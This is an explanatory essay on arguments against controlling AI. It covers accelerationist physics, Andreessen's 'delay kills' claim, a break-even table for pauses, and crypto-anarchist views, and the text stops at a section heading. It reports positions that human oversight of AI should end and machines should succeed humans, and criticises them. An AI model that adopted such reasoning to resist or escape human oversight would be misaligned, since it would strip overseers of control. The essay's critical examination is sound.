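# Arguments against controlling AI and their effect on oversight

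## What oversight of AI means and what it means to argue against it

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which people can inspect, correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Engineers oversee a model when they test it before release, and legislators do so when they make the company that built it answer for what it does. Some people argue that such control cannot work, costs too much, gives power to the wrong people or is no longer needed. Since 2022 these arguments have spread from technology and cryptocurrency circles into the United States government. Many people who make them accept some rules, and many who defend oversight dislike particular laws, so a person's view of one bill does not reliably show whether they support oversight in general.

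### Overseeing a model and overseeing its maker

Technical oversight deals with the model itself, through testing, monitoring, training and the ability to shut it down. In a hospital, for example, an AI tool reads a head scan and drafts a report, and a radiologist who spots a mistake corrects it before anyone acts on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and add a slower check, in which a designer watches the tool's results over many patients and retrains it if its accuracy drifts. They define human oversight as deliberate, meaning that somebody has the job of monitoring the system, the understanding to see when something is wrong, and the means to intervene.

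That is a stricter standard than having a person somewhere in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes people who are a necessary part of making a decision from people who oversee it. A clerk who must sign every loan that a program recommends is in the first group, and may sign without reading. An overseer is outside the normal decision process and can intervene without taking part in every decision.

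Institutional oversight governs the developer through disclosure rules, outside testing, licences, liability or a regulator. In the hospital example, it would be a law requiring the maker of the scanning tool to build it so that the radiologist can overrule it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is such a law. It requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Those duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

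Legislators have five main tools, which run roughly from light to heavy:

1. Disclosure. The developer must publish or report something, such as test results or a serious accident, and is otherwise free to carry on.
2. Outside testing. Someone who does not work for the developer examines the model.
3. Liability. People whom the model harms can sue. The law forbids nothing in advance, but a firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.
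4. Approval before release. The developer may not put the model on the market until a regulator agrees, as with new medicines.
5. A ban. The law rules out a kind of system or a kind of use, for good or for a set period.

The order is only rough, since open-ended liability could ruin a small firm that would have passed an approval process easily. It still matters for the arguments. If regulators are too slow to keep up with the technology, that is a serious objection to making every developer wait for their permission but a weak one to making developers publish what they already know.

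### How to recognise a norm

Much oversight of AI is not required by law. Laboratories test models and publish the results partly because others expect it of them, and an argument against control could weaken that expectation even if no law changed. An informal rule of this kind is called a norm. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who traces compliance to two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough people in one's community follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of them think one ought to follow it and may punish those who don't. When everybody gains from a common practice, such as driving on the right, the empirical expectation can be enough. When compliance is burdensome, each person does better by letting others comply, so the prospect of disapproval is also needed. Safety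 testing is burdensome, so an oversight norm depends partly on that prospect.

Neither conduct nor opinion is enough to reveal a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the case of the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied while they were starving. Hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer who counted gifts of meat would have concluded that the Ik had no rule about sharing, but they hunted alone because they had one. Opinion can mislead too. In another study that the encyclopedia describes, every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

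*Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh* treats sanctions for breaking a rule as a key indicator that a norm exists. For AI, the evidence for an oversight norm comes from what people say is owed, what they do, and what happens when someone falls short. Suppose a laboratory releases a powerful model without the safety report it used to publish. If it apologises or invents an excuse, the norm still has force. If rivals copy it and customers don't care, the norm is weak, even if the companies endorse it in their published principles. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, recommend surveys, experiments and vignettes (short invented cases put to respondents) for measuring the beliefs behind a norm, with child marriage as their example. They also warn that researchers are much better at measuring changes in behaviour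 than changes in belief. A handful of AI companies is harder to study than a village, and most of the evidence about them will come from documents and incidents.

Norms and laws can also diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can deliberately amend a norm the way a legislature amends a statute. A government may repeal a rule while people still expect each other to follow it, or keep the rule while that expectation fades. Norms can persist even when they do great harm to societies, as corruption does, so proving that oversight of AI is wasteful would not by itself end it.

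### More than two camps

People often describe the dispute over AI as having two sides, and have done so since at least the spring of 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the most passionate criticism came from researchers who also work on the dangers of AI and thought the letter put speculative risks ahead of harm the industry was already doing.

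*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), which first appeared in 2023, challenges the two stereotypes behind this exchange. In these stereotypes, the "ethics" camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers and thinks the root problem is social, while the "alignment" camp cares about human extinction caused by a machine with the wrong goals and thinks the problem is technical. The paper traces much of the real disagreement to how likely each group thinks it is that someone will build an AI that people cannot control. The best-known quarrel of 2023 was largely among supporters of oversight, since both groups want robust rules, doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same proposals.

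The same paper lists a dozen or so other groups that fit neither stereotype, among them open-source programmers, venture capitalists, libertarians and the cryptocurrency community. *AI discourse analyzed*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also found more than two groups. It took about 400,000 tweets from some 740 accounts, had an AI model summarise each account's views, and grouped the summaries. This produced five groups, including a "Pragmatic Safety Establishment", "Open Source Democratizers" and "Paradigm Skeptics". The exact number probably depends partly on the method, but a reasonable method would be unlikely to produce only two.

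*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) is a more useful guide to American politics at the end of 2026. The Higher Ground Institute updated it three days after the November midterm elections, and it lists six factions. The Tech Right, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, expects abundance from AI and holds that regulation protects established firms and helps China. It wants one federal law to override state laws. AI Safety fears catastrophe and wants binding rules on the most advanced laboratories, and much of its political money comes from one of those laboratories, Anthropic. AI Ethics grew out of work on bias and discrimination. AI Populists think the problem is who controls the technology, not the technology itself, and want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who takes it. MAGA Populists belong to President Trump's base. Justen's *A guide to the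 AI tribes* describes them as distrusting large technology companies and worrying about jobs, children and religious life. Pragmatists mostly work on the wording of bills.

Gage rightly objects to sorting political spending into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" label covers both a network funded largely by Anthropic and a group whose stated aim is to make AI money "politically toxic". Party labels also hide disagreements within parties and common ground between them. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a right divided between technology libertarians such as Andreessen and Elon Musk and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has been looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance. Arguments against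 control come mainly from the Tech Right, but others make them too, and a libertarian who fears government surveillance may want tight limits on what the government does with AI.

### Objecting to a rule, to control, or to the people who want it

A framing presents an issue in a way that settles in advance which question is up for discussion. For example, Gage notes in *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the same guide, that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction, discrimination to another and the protection of children to a third, while the Tech Right takes it for disguised regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs, often by keeping out smaller rivals. Anyone who accepts that last meaning of "safety" has no reason to ask whether a safety rule would make anything safer. An anti-control framing works the same way, by presenting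 control itself, rather than one particular rule, as futile, harmful, illegitimate or obsolete.

People who want strict oversight of AI often object to particular rules, which is different from arguing against control. Gage reports that child-safety campaigners agree that AI companies should be accountable but disagree on the remedy. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wants companies to verify users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes age checks, which it regards as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

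A fair way to tell whether a critic opposes a particular rule or oversight itself is to ask what they would accept instead. Someone who objects only to the rule can usually describe a better one. The test is imperfect, because a person who finds a new technical fault in every proposal ends up opposing them all, just like someone who rejects them on principle, and the two can be told apart only by their record over several years. The Tech Right's call for a single federal law is similarly hard to classify, because such a law would move control from the states to Washington if it imposed real duties but would eliminate control if it were nearly empty.

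Attacks on motive are another kind of argument, and every side makes them. Bristow and colleagues record the charge that fear of extinction comes from an elitist or even eugenicist ideology, and the opposite charge that complaints about present harm are really about status. They also record a suspicion that companies like to talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and encourages rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Some of these charges may be true, and motives are a good reason to read a proposal closely. But they don't show whether the proposal would work, since selfish companies and sincere campaigners can both propose sound rules or useless ones.

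The regulatory capture argument has two versions, and speakers slide between them. One is a claim about motive, that a rule's supporters want it in order to crush their rivals. The other is that the rule will crush small firms, whatever anyone intends. One can check this claim about effects by looking at who has to comply and what it costs them.

### The four claims

Four claims about effects and facts remain once the disputes over drafting and motive are set aside.

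One argument against controlling AI is that control cannot work. Its broadest form comes from followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, wants faster technological progress and trusts markets to guide it. Researchers who study oversight make a more modest version of the argument. Gaube and colleagues report that human overseers miss errors and sometimes add their own, and that bad design can produce an "illusion of human control", in which a person is responsible but lacks the power to prevent harm. They conclude that oversight needs better design, whereas an accelerationist would conclude that it should be abandoned. Both positions draw on the same evidence of failure, but they differ on how much of that failure can be fixed.

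One argument against controlling AI is that the losses outweigh the benefits. Andreessen and other accelerationists point to lives not saved and discoveries not made while AI is delayed, and David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump made his AI and cryptocurrency adviser, points to the race with China. The argument can be true even if control works perfectly. Supporting it requires measuring the delay and comparing the value of what arrives late with the harm avoided.

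One argument against controlling AI is that control gives power to the wrong people. Justen, who works at a journalism centre supported by a major funder of AI safety, finds that some accelerationists fear a government will use AI rules to dominate its citizens, or that large firms will use talk of safety to shut out start-ups and open-source developers. The AI Populists also worry about who holds power, but they conclude that the companies should be controlled more. The argument is also in tension with the claim that control cannot work. One can hold both, since a rule might fail to make AI safer and still burden small firms. But someone who says that governments are unable to restrain AI, and also that they will use their restraints on AI to build a tyranny, needs to explain how both can be true.

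One of the four claims is that control is no longer needed. Accelerationists who consider the risk of catastrophe negligible make this claim, often adding that many AI systems competing in a market will keep one another in check. Some cryptocurrency thinkers make a version of it when they argue that code can take the place of an authority. This claim depends more than the other three on when it is made. Even if today's models are harmless, the case for dropping oversight also requires some reason to expect that the next ones will be.

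## The accelerationist argument that control fails and delay kills

The broadest claim that nobody can control AI comes from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a short set of notes about physics that became the founding text of effective accelerationism. It appeared in July 2022 in the newsletter of "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The notes start with the origin of life and end with a case against regulating technology. In 2023 Marc Andreessen added the moral charge that slowing AI down kills the people it would have saved.

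### From free energy to free markets

The notes rest on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. England proposed that matter driven by an outside supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. The founders of e/acc treat life as one of those forms. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. A bacterium takes in free energy, uses it to copy itself and gives off heat, and its copies do the same. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.

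They then extend the argument from bacteria to economies. Evolution favours whatever replicates well. Intelligence does a similar job faster, because an animal that can tell where food is does not have to wait for its descendants to evolve towards it. People form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources tend to go to the organisations that are useful to civilisation as a whole, so the founders call capitalism "a form of intelligence" that finds energy and uses it to make civilisation grow.

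The argument so far is a description, whether or not it is correct. Accelerationists also recommend that people help speed up the process and so follow the "will of the universe". The founders write openly about their faith in it.

A footnote credits the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land described markets and technology as a single process that reinforces itself and escapes human direction, and he did not expect it to be good for humans. He also rejected moral appeals. Xenogothic's *How Green Was My Velocity* (2019) quotes a comment from @Outsideness, an account of Land's, that accelerationism "was meant to raze all of this moral exhortation". Verdon and his friends kept Land's runaway process and added the promise that it leads somewhere wonderful. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023)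 dismisses the result as a rebranding of "neoliberalist market optimism". That is fair about the policies but misses how odd the philosophy is, because the e/acc founders defend markets for increasing the amount of intelligence in the universe, whoever or whatever has it, rather than for serving people, as ordinary market liberals do.

### Why the founders think control must fail

Suppose a government caps the computing power that a laboratory may use to train a model. The notes contain four reasons to expect trouble.

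Officials work with crude models. They may foresee the first effect of the cap, and perhaps the industry's reaction, but not what follows from that reaction. They also have partial information, since news reaches them late and loses accuracy at each level of the hierarchy. The founders add that total surveillance would not solve this, because any model simple enough for a human to understand is too simple for a chaotic system. Leaders can also be corrupt, and a hierarchy passes the damage down to everyone below them. Officials suppress variety because uniform things are easier to govern, and over a long enough period this makes a system lose to others that can vary.

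The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument of this kind in 1945. He pointed out that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, much of it about particular times and places, so no planner could collect it all. Prices partly replace the planner. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and buyers use less without having to know why. The e/acc founders go further than Hayek, arguing that a planner would fail even with all the information.

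Hayek's argument works very well against a ministry that decides how much tin each factory gets, but much less well against safety rules. A price reflects the costs that buyers and sellers bear. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe does to strangers, unless a law makes buyers or sellers pay for that harm. Hayek himself thought a competitive economy was compatible with bans on poisonous substances. Knowledge about frontier models is also much less scattered than knowledge about tin. A few laboratories hold most of it, and a disclosure rule gives more people access to it.

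The founders also assume that overseeing something means steering it towards a chosen goal, which engineers call optimal control. Most oversight is less ambitious, and stopping something usually takes less knowledge than directing it. A stock exchange can halt trading during a crash without knowing where prices should be, and an inspector can ground a plane with a cracked wing without knowing how to run an airline. Stopping something can still be a mistake, and the founders' warning about side effects applies when it is.

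The point about corruptible leaders is stronger, and some people who know AI models well make it too. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records an exchange with antra, who opposes a pause on AI development because it would give governments and committees more power. Antra thinks committees have done good only when the public was not watching or the question was not contentious. AI is now contentious, and the public is watching. But a laboratory is also a hierarchy, and removing the regulator leaves its chief executive with fewer people to answer to. The risk of corruption is therefore a reason to divide power, which is one purpose of oversight.

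The theory also has an internal problem. If civilisation is so chaotic that no human-sized model can predict what a regulation will do, then nobody can predict that leaving civilisation alone will produce "greater and smarter civilizations" either, including the founders, whose own model fits on a couple of pages.

Politics probably mattered as much as physics. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation from that March, Verdon recalls that the founders bonded by mocking effective altruists, AI safety and a wider "hallmonitor complex" of people who "seek to control our lives".

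### What Fisher's theorem says about variety

The founders support their claim about variety with a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. They state it as saying that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals differ. Fisher's claim was narrower: natural selection by itself raises average fitness at a rate equal to the *additive genetic* variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. The theorem leaves out anything else that changes at the same time, such as a worsening climate or a new predator, so average fitness can fall without contradicting it.

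For example, suppose two equally common types of bacteria reproduce by copying themselves. One leaves 1.0 descendants per generation on average and the other leaves 1.2, so mean fitness is 1.1. Each type is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. When generations don't overlap, the rise in mean fitness is the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. This matches a direct count, in which the faster type makes up 54.5% of the next generation and the new mean is about 1.109.

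If both types had a fitness of 1.1, their shares of the population would not change, so the founders are right that selection needs variety. But selection also reduces variety. After 25 generations the faster type is about 99% of the population, and further selection can improve almost nothing. Evolution gets new variety from mutation, and markets get it from new firms. A market that one firm has won may get very little new variety, and sometimes new firms can enter only because of a regulator.

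The larger problem is that "fitness" means reproductive success, which is different from welfare. A flu strain that spreads faster is fitter than a milder one. For a product, the closest equivalent is how quickly people adopt it, and an app they cannot put down may spread faster than one that does them good. There is also a limit to how much variety is desirable. Trying a thousand business models is wise because the failures go bankrupt and the rest carry on. But if one failure could kill everybody, each extra experiment adds to the danger, and such a failure would leave no survivors for selection to improve.

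### What England's theory shows

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derive the theory for many particles in a container whose surroundings stay at a constant temperature, while an outside force that changes over time does work on them. They start from the physicist Gavin Crooks's result that the more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run backwards. For example, friction stops a rolling ball and slightly warms the table, but nobody sees the table cool down and set the ball rolling.

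From this they compare two outcomes, A and B, that the same starting point could lead to:

ln(P_A / P_B) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P is the probability of reaching an outcome in a given time, and each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω counts the microscopic arrangements that would look like that outcome. A puddle, for example, has more possible arrangements than a snowflake. R is the probability of going back to the start in the same time. It is in the equation because a low barrier between two states makes it easier to move in both directions. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way, divided by the temperature, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one path to another.

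The e/acc reading is based only on Ψ and leaves out the equation's other terms. The equation implies that, among outcomes with equal Ω and R, the likelier ones are those that form while reliably absorbing and releasing a lot of energy. When Ω and R differ, they can easily outweigh the heat. R is also very hard to calculate. Perunov and colleagues concede that knowing the reversal probabilities in full would require knowing every transition rate in the system, at which point one might as well simulate the whole system.

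*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022), a sympathetic introduction to the subject, calls the link between the theory and real physical systems "still somewhat controversial". Marsh explains that a path that absorbs work is more likely than the same path in reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same start. He also describes a simulated chemical reaction, which England helped to design, in which absorbing work pushed the system into states that were worse at absorbing it. Similarly, when a singer shatters a wine glass, the shards are much worse at absorbing the sound than the glass was.

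England's theory of driven matter is interesting physics, but e/acc applies it to things it was not built for, such as the universe, which has no surroundings to give heat to and no outside force driving it. It is also strange to credit civilisation with entropy on that scale, because the merger of two black holes of three solar masses each produces more entropy than a civilisation using all the light of the Milky Way would produce over the present age of the universe.

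Thermodynamics also determines the direction of a change but not its speed. At room temperature and pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, yet the diamonds in rings have not turned into graphite. A log would release free energy by burning, but it doesn't burn until somebody lights it. How fast a change happens depends on barriers, which are the subject of kinetics, and faster is often worse, as when someone mixes the wrong chemicals. The second law therefore gives no reason to think that civilisation ought to use energy sooner. England's equation deals with finite times only because it includes R, the term for barriers.

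Even if the physics were perfect, it would not follow that people should do what the universe tends to do. A reader commenting on the original notes imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. If accelerationists reply that resisting the universe is pointless, they imply that the tendency needs no movement to help it and that no regulator could obstruct it.

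### Andreessen's charge that delay kills

The argument about deaths does not depend on any of this physics. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and published two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, Andreessen (2023) promised an AI tutor for every child and an AI collaborator for every scientist, and called the spread of AI "a moral obligation". He called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. He also asked what test could ever prove the fear wrong. He accepted one danger, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

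Whether an AI is alive has little to do with whether it is dangerous. A chess program isn't alive, but it still captures its opponent's pieces. People who worry about AI are concerned with what a capable system does to pursue an objective it acquired in training, whether or not it has conscious desires. Asking for a test is reasonable, but Andreessen should also provide one for his claim that people will stay in control. In marginal notes on the essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" when listing its benefits but as mere code when discussing its dangers.

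In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that could have been prevented by an AI that was stopped from existing "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of what he described as a six-decade campaign of demoralisation. This is a pure anti-control framing because it condemns risk management itself rather than any particular rule.

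Andreessen draws on Hayek throughout the manifesto, arguing that the real information is "on the edges" and that the centre "knows nothing". Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, calls the manifesto a creed more than a political programme and counts 113 uses of "we believe". The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes Verdon's pseudonym and Nick Land. Andreessen also borrows Land's "techno-capital machine" but, unlike Land, insists that it "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology.

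Andreessen's best evidence is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. The cause is debatable, but he is right that the harm from too much caution stays hidden. People killed by something a regulator approved can be identified, and their deaths lead to lawsuits, but nobody knows who would have been saved by something a regulator blocked. Defenders of oversight should admit that this gives officials a reason to be too cautious.

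404 Media called his target a strawman, and Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shared much of his optimism but wanted more care about which technologies come first. Fortune's point about medicine has since weakened. By November 2026 serious people were calling for a halt to the most advanced AI, and because scientists use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, a halt could well delay some cures. The number of lives AI might end can at least be estimated.

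### A break-even calculation

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that AI would save 10 million lives a year, out of the roughly 60 million people who die annually. A delay of six months then costs 5 million lives. There are about 8 billion people, so if the delay lowers the risk that AI kills everyone by 5 million divided by 8 billion, the expected deaths cancel out. That is 0.0625%, or about 0.06 percentage points. In general,

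break-even cut in risk = (lives saved per year × years of delay) / world population

| Lives AI would save each year | Length of delay | Deaths from the delay | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 months | 5 million | 0.06 |
| 60 million (all deaths) | 6 months | 30 million | 0.4 |
| 10 million | 5 years | 50 million | 0.6 |
| 60 million | 5 years | 300 million | 3.8 |
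| 60 million | 50 years | 3 billion | 37.5 |

Andreessen's premise is correct if AI saves any lives and a delay postpones that. His conclusion doesn't follow, because a short delay can lead to millions of deaths and still be worth it. For somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 5%, the six-month delay in the first row has to remove only about an eightieth of that risk to be justified.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that a delay lowers the risk at all. Six months of hard work on safety might lower it, but the risk might rise if the most careful laboratory stops for six months while the others catch up. The delay would then cause deaths both by holding back benefits and by making extinction more likely. The calculation also assumes that a delay holds back every benefit, which favors Andreessen's side, since hospitals could keep using existing models during a pause in training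 new ones. It counts an 85-year-old and a child equally, and it ignores everyone not yet born. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths and the break-even falls close to zero. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is zero will reject any delay, and most of the disagreement between Andreessen and his critics is about how large that risk is.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most careful case for accepting risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares ageing to a fatal condition, and building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for it. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, somebody with 40 years left, who would live another 1,000 if superintelligence went well, has the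 same life expectancy with or without a gamble that carries a 96% chance of death.

The 96% figure is consistent with the table because it compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, whereas a government usually has to choose between now and a bit later. About 0.75% of people die in an average year, so even on Bostrom's terms, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom also notes in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that judging which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors.

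### Machines as successors

Andreessen takes human lives into account, whereas the e/acc founders have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they do not mind whether minds run on brains or chips. They reason that most free energy lies beyond the Earth and that machines can reach it more easily than biological bodies can. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth, and point out that humans would not exist if every earlier species had prevented rival branches from evolving. On this view, human control of AI should eventually end because better minds will have arrived.

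One worry is that the successors might be intelligent but feel nothing, leaving a universe full of machines with nobody to enjoy it. The notes reply that such "zombie" minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They give no evidence for this, and bacteria have thrived for billions of years without any sign of an inner life.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to thermodynamics. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so there is no agreed view of how the world should be run; that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works; that they will not stop at the human level; and that over time the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power. He concludes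 that succession, to AIs or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable, and he thinks people should prepare for it and can even be proud of it. He has also compared calls for central control of AI to calls for central control of people. He argues that both come from fear, and that people have flourished through decentralised cooperation, in which those with different goals trade and work together because each gains.

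Sutton is right that people owe a lot to that kind of cooperation. But it works partly because no single person is much stronger than everybody else, and because courts and police deal with those who cheat. When one side has been far stronger, as European settlers often were, trade has tended to give way to conquest. The last of Sutton's four steps predicts that kind of imbalance, with the more intelligent side taking over. If that prediction is correct, the hope of cooperation among rough equals gives no comfort.

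Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't settle when it should happen. People who favour succession often compare AIs to children, but parents who expect their children to take over one day still supervise them for nearly two decades. Oversight gives people time to find out whether AIs feel anything and whether they care about anything worth caring about. It can be relaxed later, whereas a handover to the wrong successor can't be reversed. The 8 billion people alive today also haven't agreed to be replaced.

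### The fear of losing momentum

All the short delays in the table rest on the assumption that development would resume after a pause. wolajacy (2026) argues that it would not in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post of 30 November on the forum LessWrong. The post attributes AI progress to two forces, Moore's law (the long-run fall in the price of computing power) and rising investment. Moore's law is slow and steady, but investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the markets, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period without money or progress. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and so reverses the title of a well-known book warning about AI: "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

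This is a better argument than Andreessen's because it implies a longer delay. If a six-month pause means fifty years, the break-even moves from the top of the table to the bottom. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cited human cloning and the editing of inherited genes as precedents, since it is unclear whether anyone will ever lift the bans on them. Nuclear power, Andreessen's example, may be a more worrying precedent because it stalled for decades even though it had paying customers.

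Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, had rejected the premise three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to a man on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will notice that too.

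wolajacy's own account also gives a reason to doubt that a winter would be permanent. Moore's law would carry on during the pause. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $300 million after ten years, and far more companies could afford to restart. The published research would still be there. And if investment is as fragile as wolajacy says, an ordinary market crash could end the boom without any pause, so racing ahead doesn't protect against that danger either.

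A pause's design also affects how much momentum it destroys. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a pause in which a single leading laboratory stops its frontier training and moves the staff to products and to alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. It resumes training if the other laboratories do not follow. The company would keep its researchers and go on selling its existing models, so investors would have less reason to pull out than under a worldwide ban with no end date. No leading laboratory has tried such a pause, so both sides are guessing how investors would react.

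## The cryptocurrency argument that code can replace authorities

The e/acc founders distrust officials because they think officials know too little. Cryptocurrency users have an older objection. They argue that a computer program can do some of the work people now leave to banks and courts, and that nobody can bribe or threaten a program. The idea began with people who wanted private messages and payments. By February 2026 a developer was using it to promote AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. These agents were supposed to earn enough money to keep running without any human involvement.

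### From private messages to network states

Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, set out the idea in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which he handed out at a cryptography conference in 1988. In September 1992 he read it aloud at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group of programmers who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. May expected it to let strangers trade and sign contracts without learning each other's names. He thought governments would then lose much of their power to tax and regulate, and that computers would soon be fast enough to make the change "essentially unstoppable". He later explained in *Cyphernomicon* that he had imitated the *Communist Manifesto* as an ironic joke. Both manifestos predict a revolution that its opponents cannot prevent.

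May accepted that many of the government's worries would be valid, because anonymous markets would trade in stolen material and even in "assassinations and extortion", but he thought this would not stop the technology from spreading. His claim is therefore a prediction about who will have power, and someone could believe it and still want governments to resist for as long as they can.

Eric Hughes, another founder of the group, gave a better reason to want the technology, which was privacy. *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (Hughes, 1993) defines privacy as the power to choose what one reveals about oneself. Someone who buys a magazine with cash has that power, because the clerk doesn't need to know who the customer is. Electronic payments take it away unless someone designs them to be anonymous. Hughes did not expect governments or companies to grant privacy out of kindness, so the cypherpunks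 would write the software themselves and give it away, knowing that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". He added that privacy needs a social contract and extends only as far as other people's cooperation, a qualification that later writers mostly dropped.

The cypherpunks largely won the dispute over encryption. The United States relaxed its export controls on strong encryption around 2000, and such encryption now protects ordinary online shopping. Encryption was a favorable case for their theory because the software is small, runs on any computer and relies on published mathematics.

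John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, turned the argument into one about legitimacy. The United States had just passed a telecommunications law that, by his account, made swearing online punishable by a fine of $250,000. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told governments that they had "no moral right to rule us", because nobody online had consented to their rule. He also said they had no means of enforcement that people online had reason to fear, because people online have no bodies to arrest. He promised that people online would deal with real wrongs themselves but did not say how. He accepted that governments would go on ruling people's bodies, which concedes a lot, because everyone who goes online has a body and every server is in some country. In 1997 the Supreme Court, itself part of the government, struck down the indecency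 provisions that had provoked him.

The fullest modern version of this argument is *The Network State* (2022), a book by Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He defines a network state as a close-knit online community that can act together, crowdfunds territory around the world and eventually wins diplomatic recognition. In a chapter called *God, State, Network*, Srinivasan argues that people once refrained from theft because they feared God, and later because they feared the police. In future, he says, the network will make theft impossible, because nobody can spend a coin without its secret key. He also thinks code is fairer than judges, because two courts may rule differently on similar facts, while a computer gives the same output whenever it runs the same code on the same input. He expects programs to take over much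 of what contract law does.

Srinivasan admits that states still win many of these fights, citing China's crackdown on cryptocurrency and the arrest of Ross Ulbricht, who ran an online drug market that took payment in bitcoin. Econlib's *Balaji-land* raises the more basic difficulty that if members of a network state keep all their existing duties to the country they live in, they have joined something like an international club.

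The chapter also applies the argument to AI. Srinivasan dismisses the field of AI ethics as "centralized political control by another name" and says its purpose is to keep the American establishment monitoring programmers. His objection is to the field's motive, so it would apply equally to a useful test for bias and a useless one.

### What "code is law" meant

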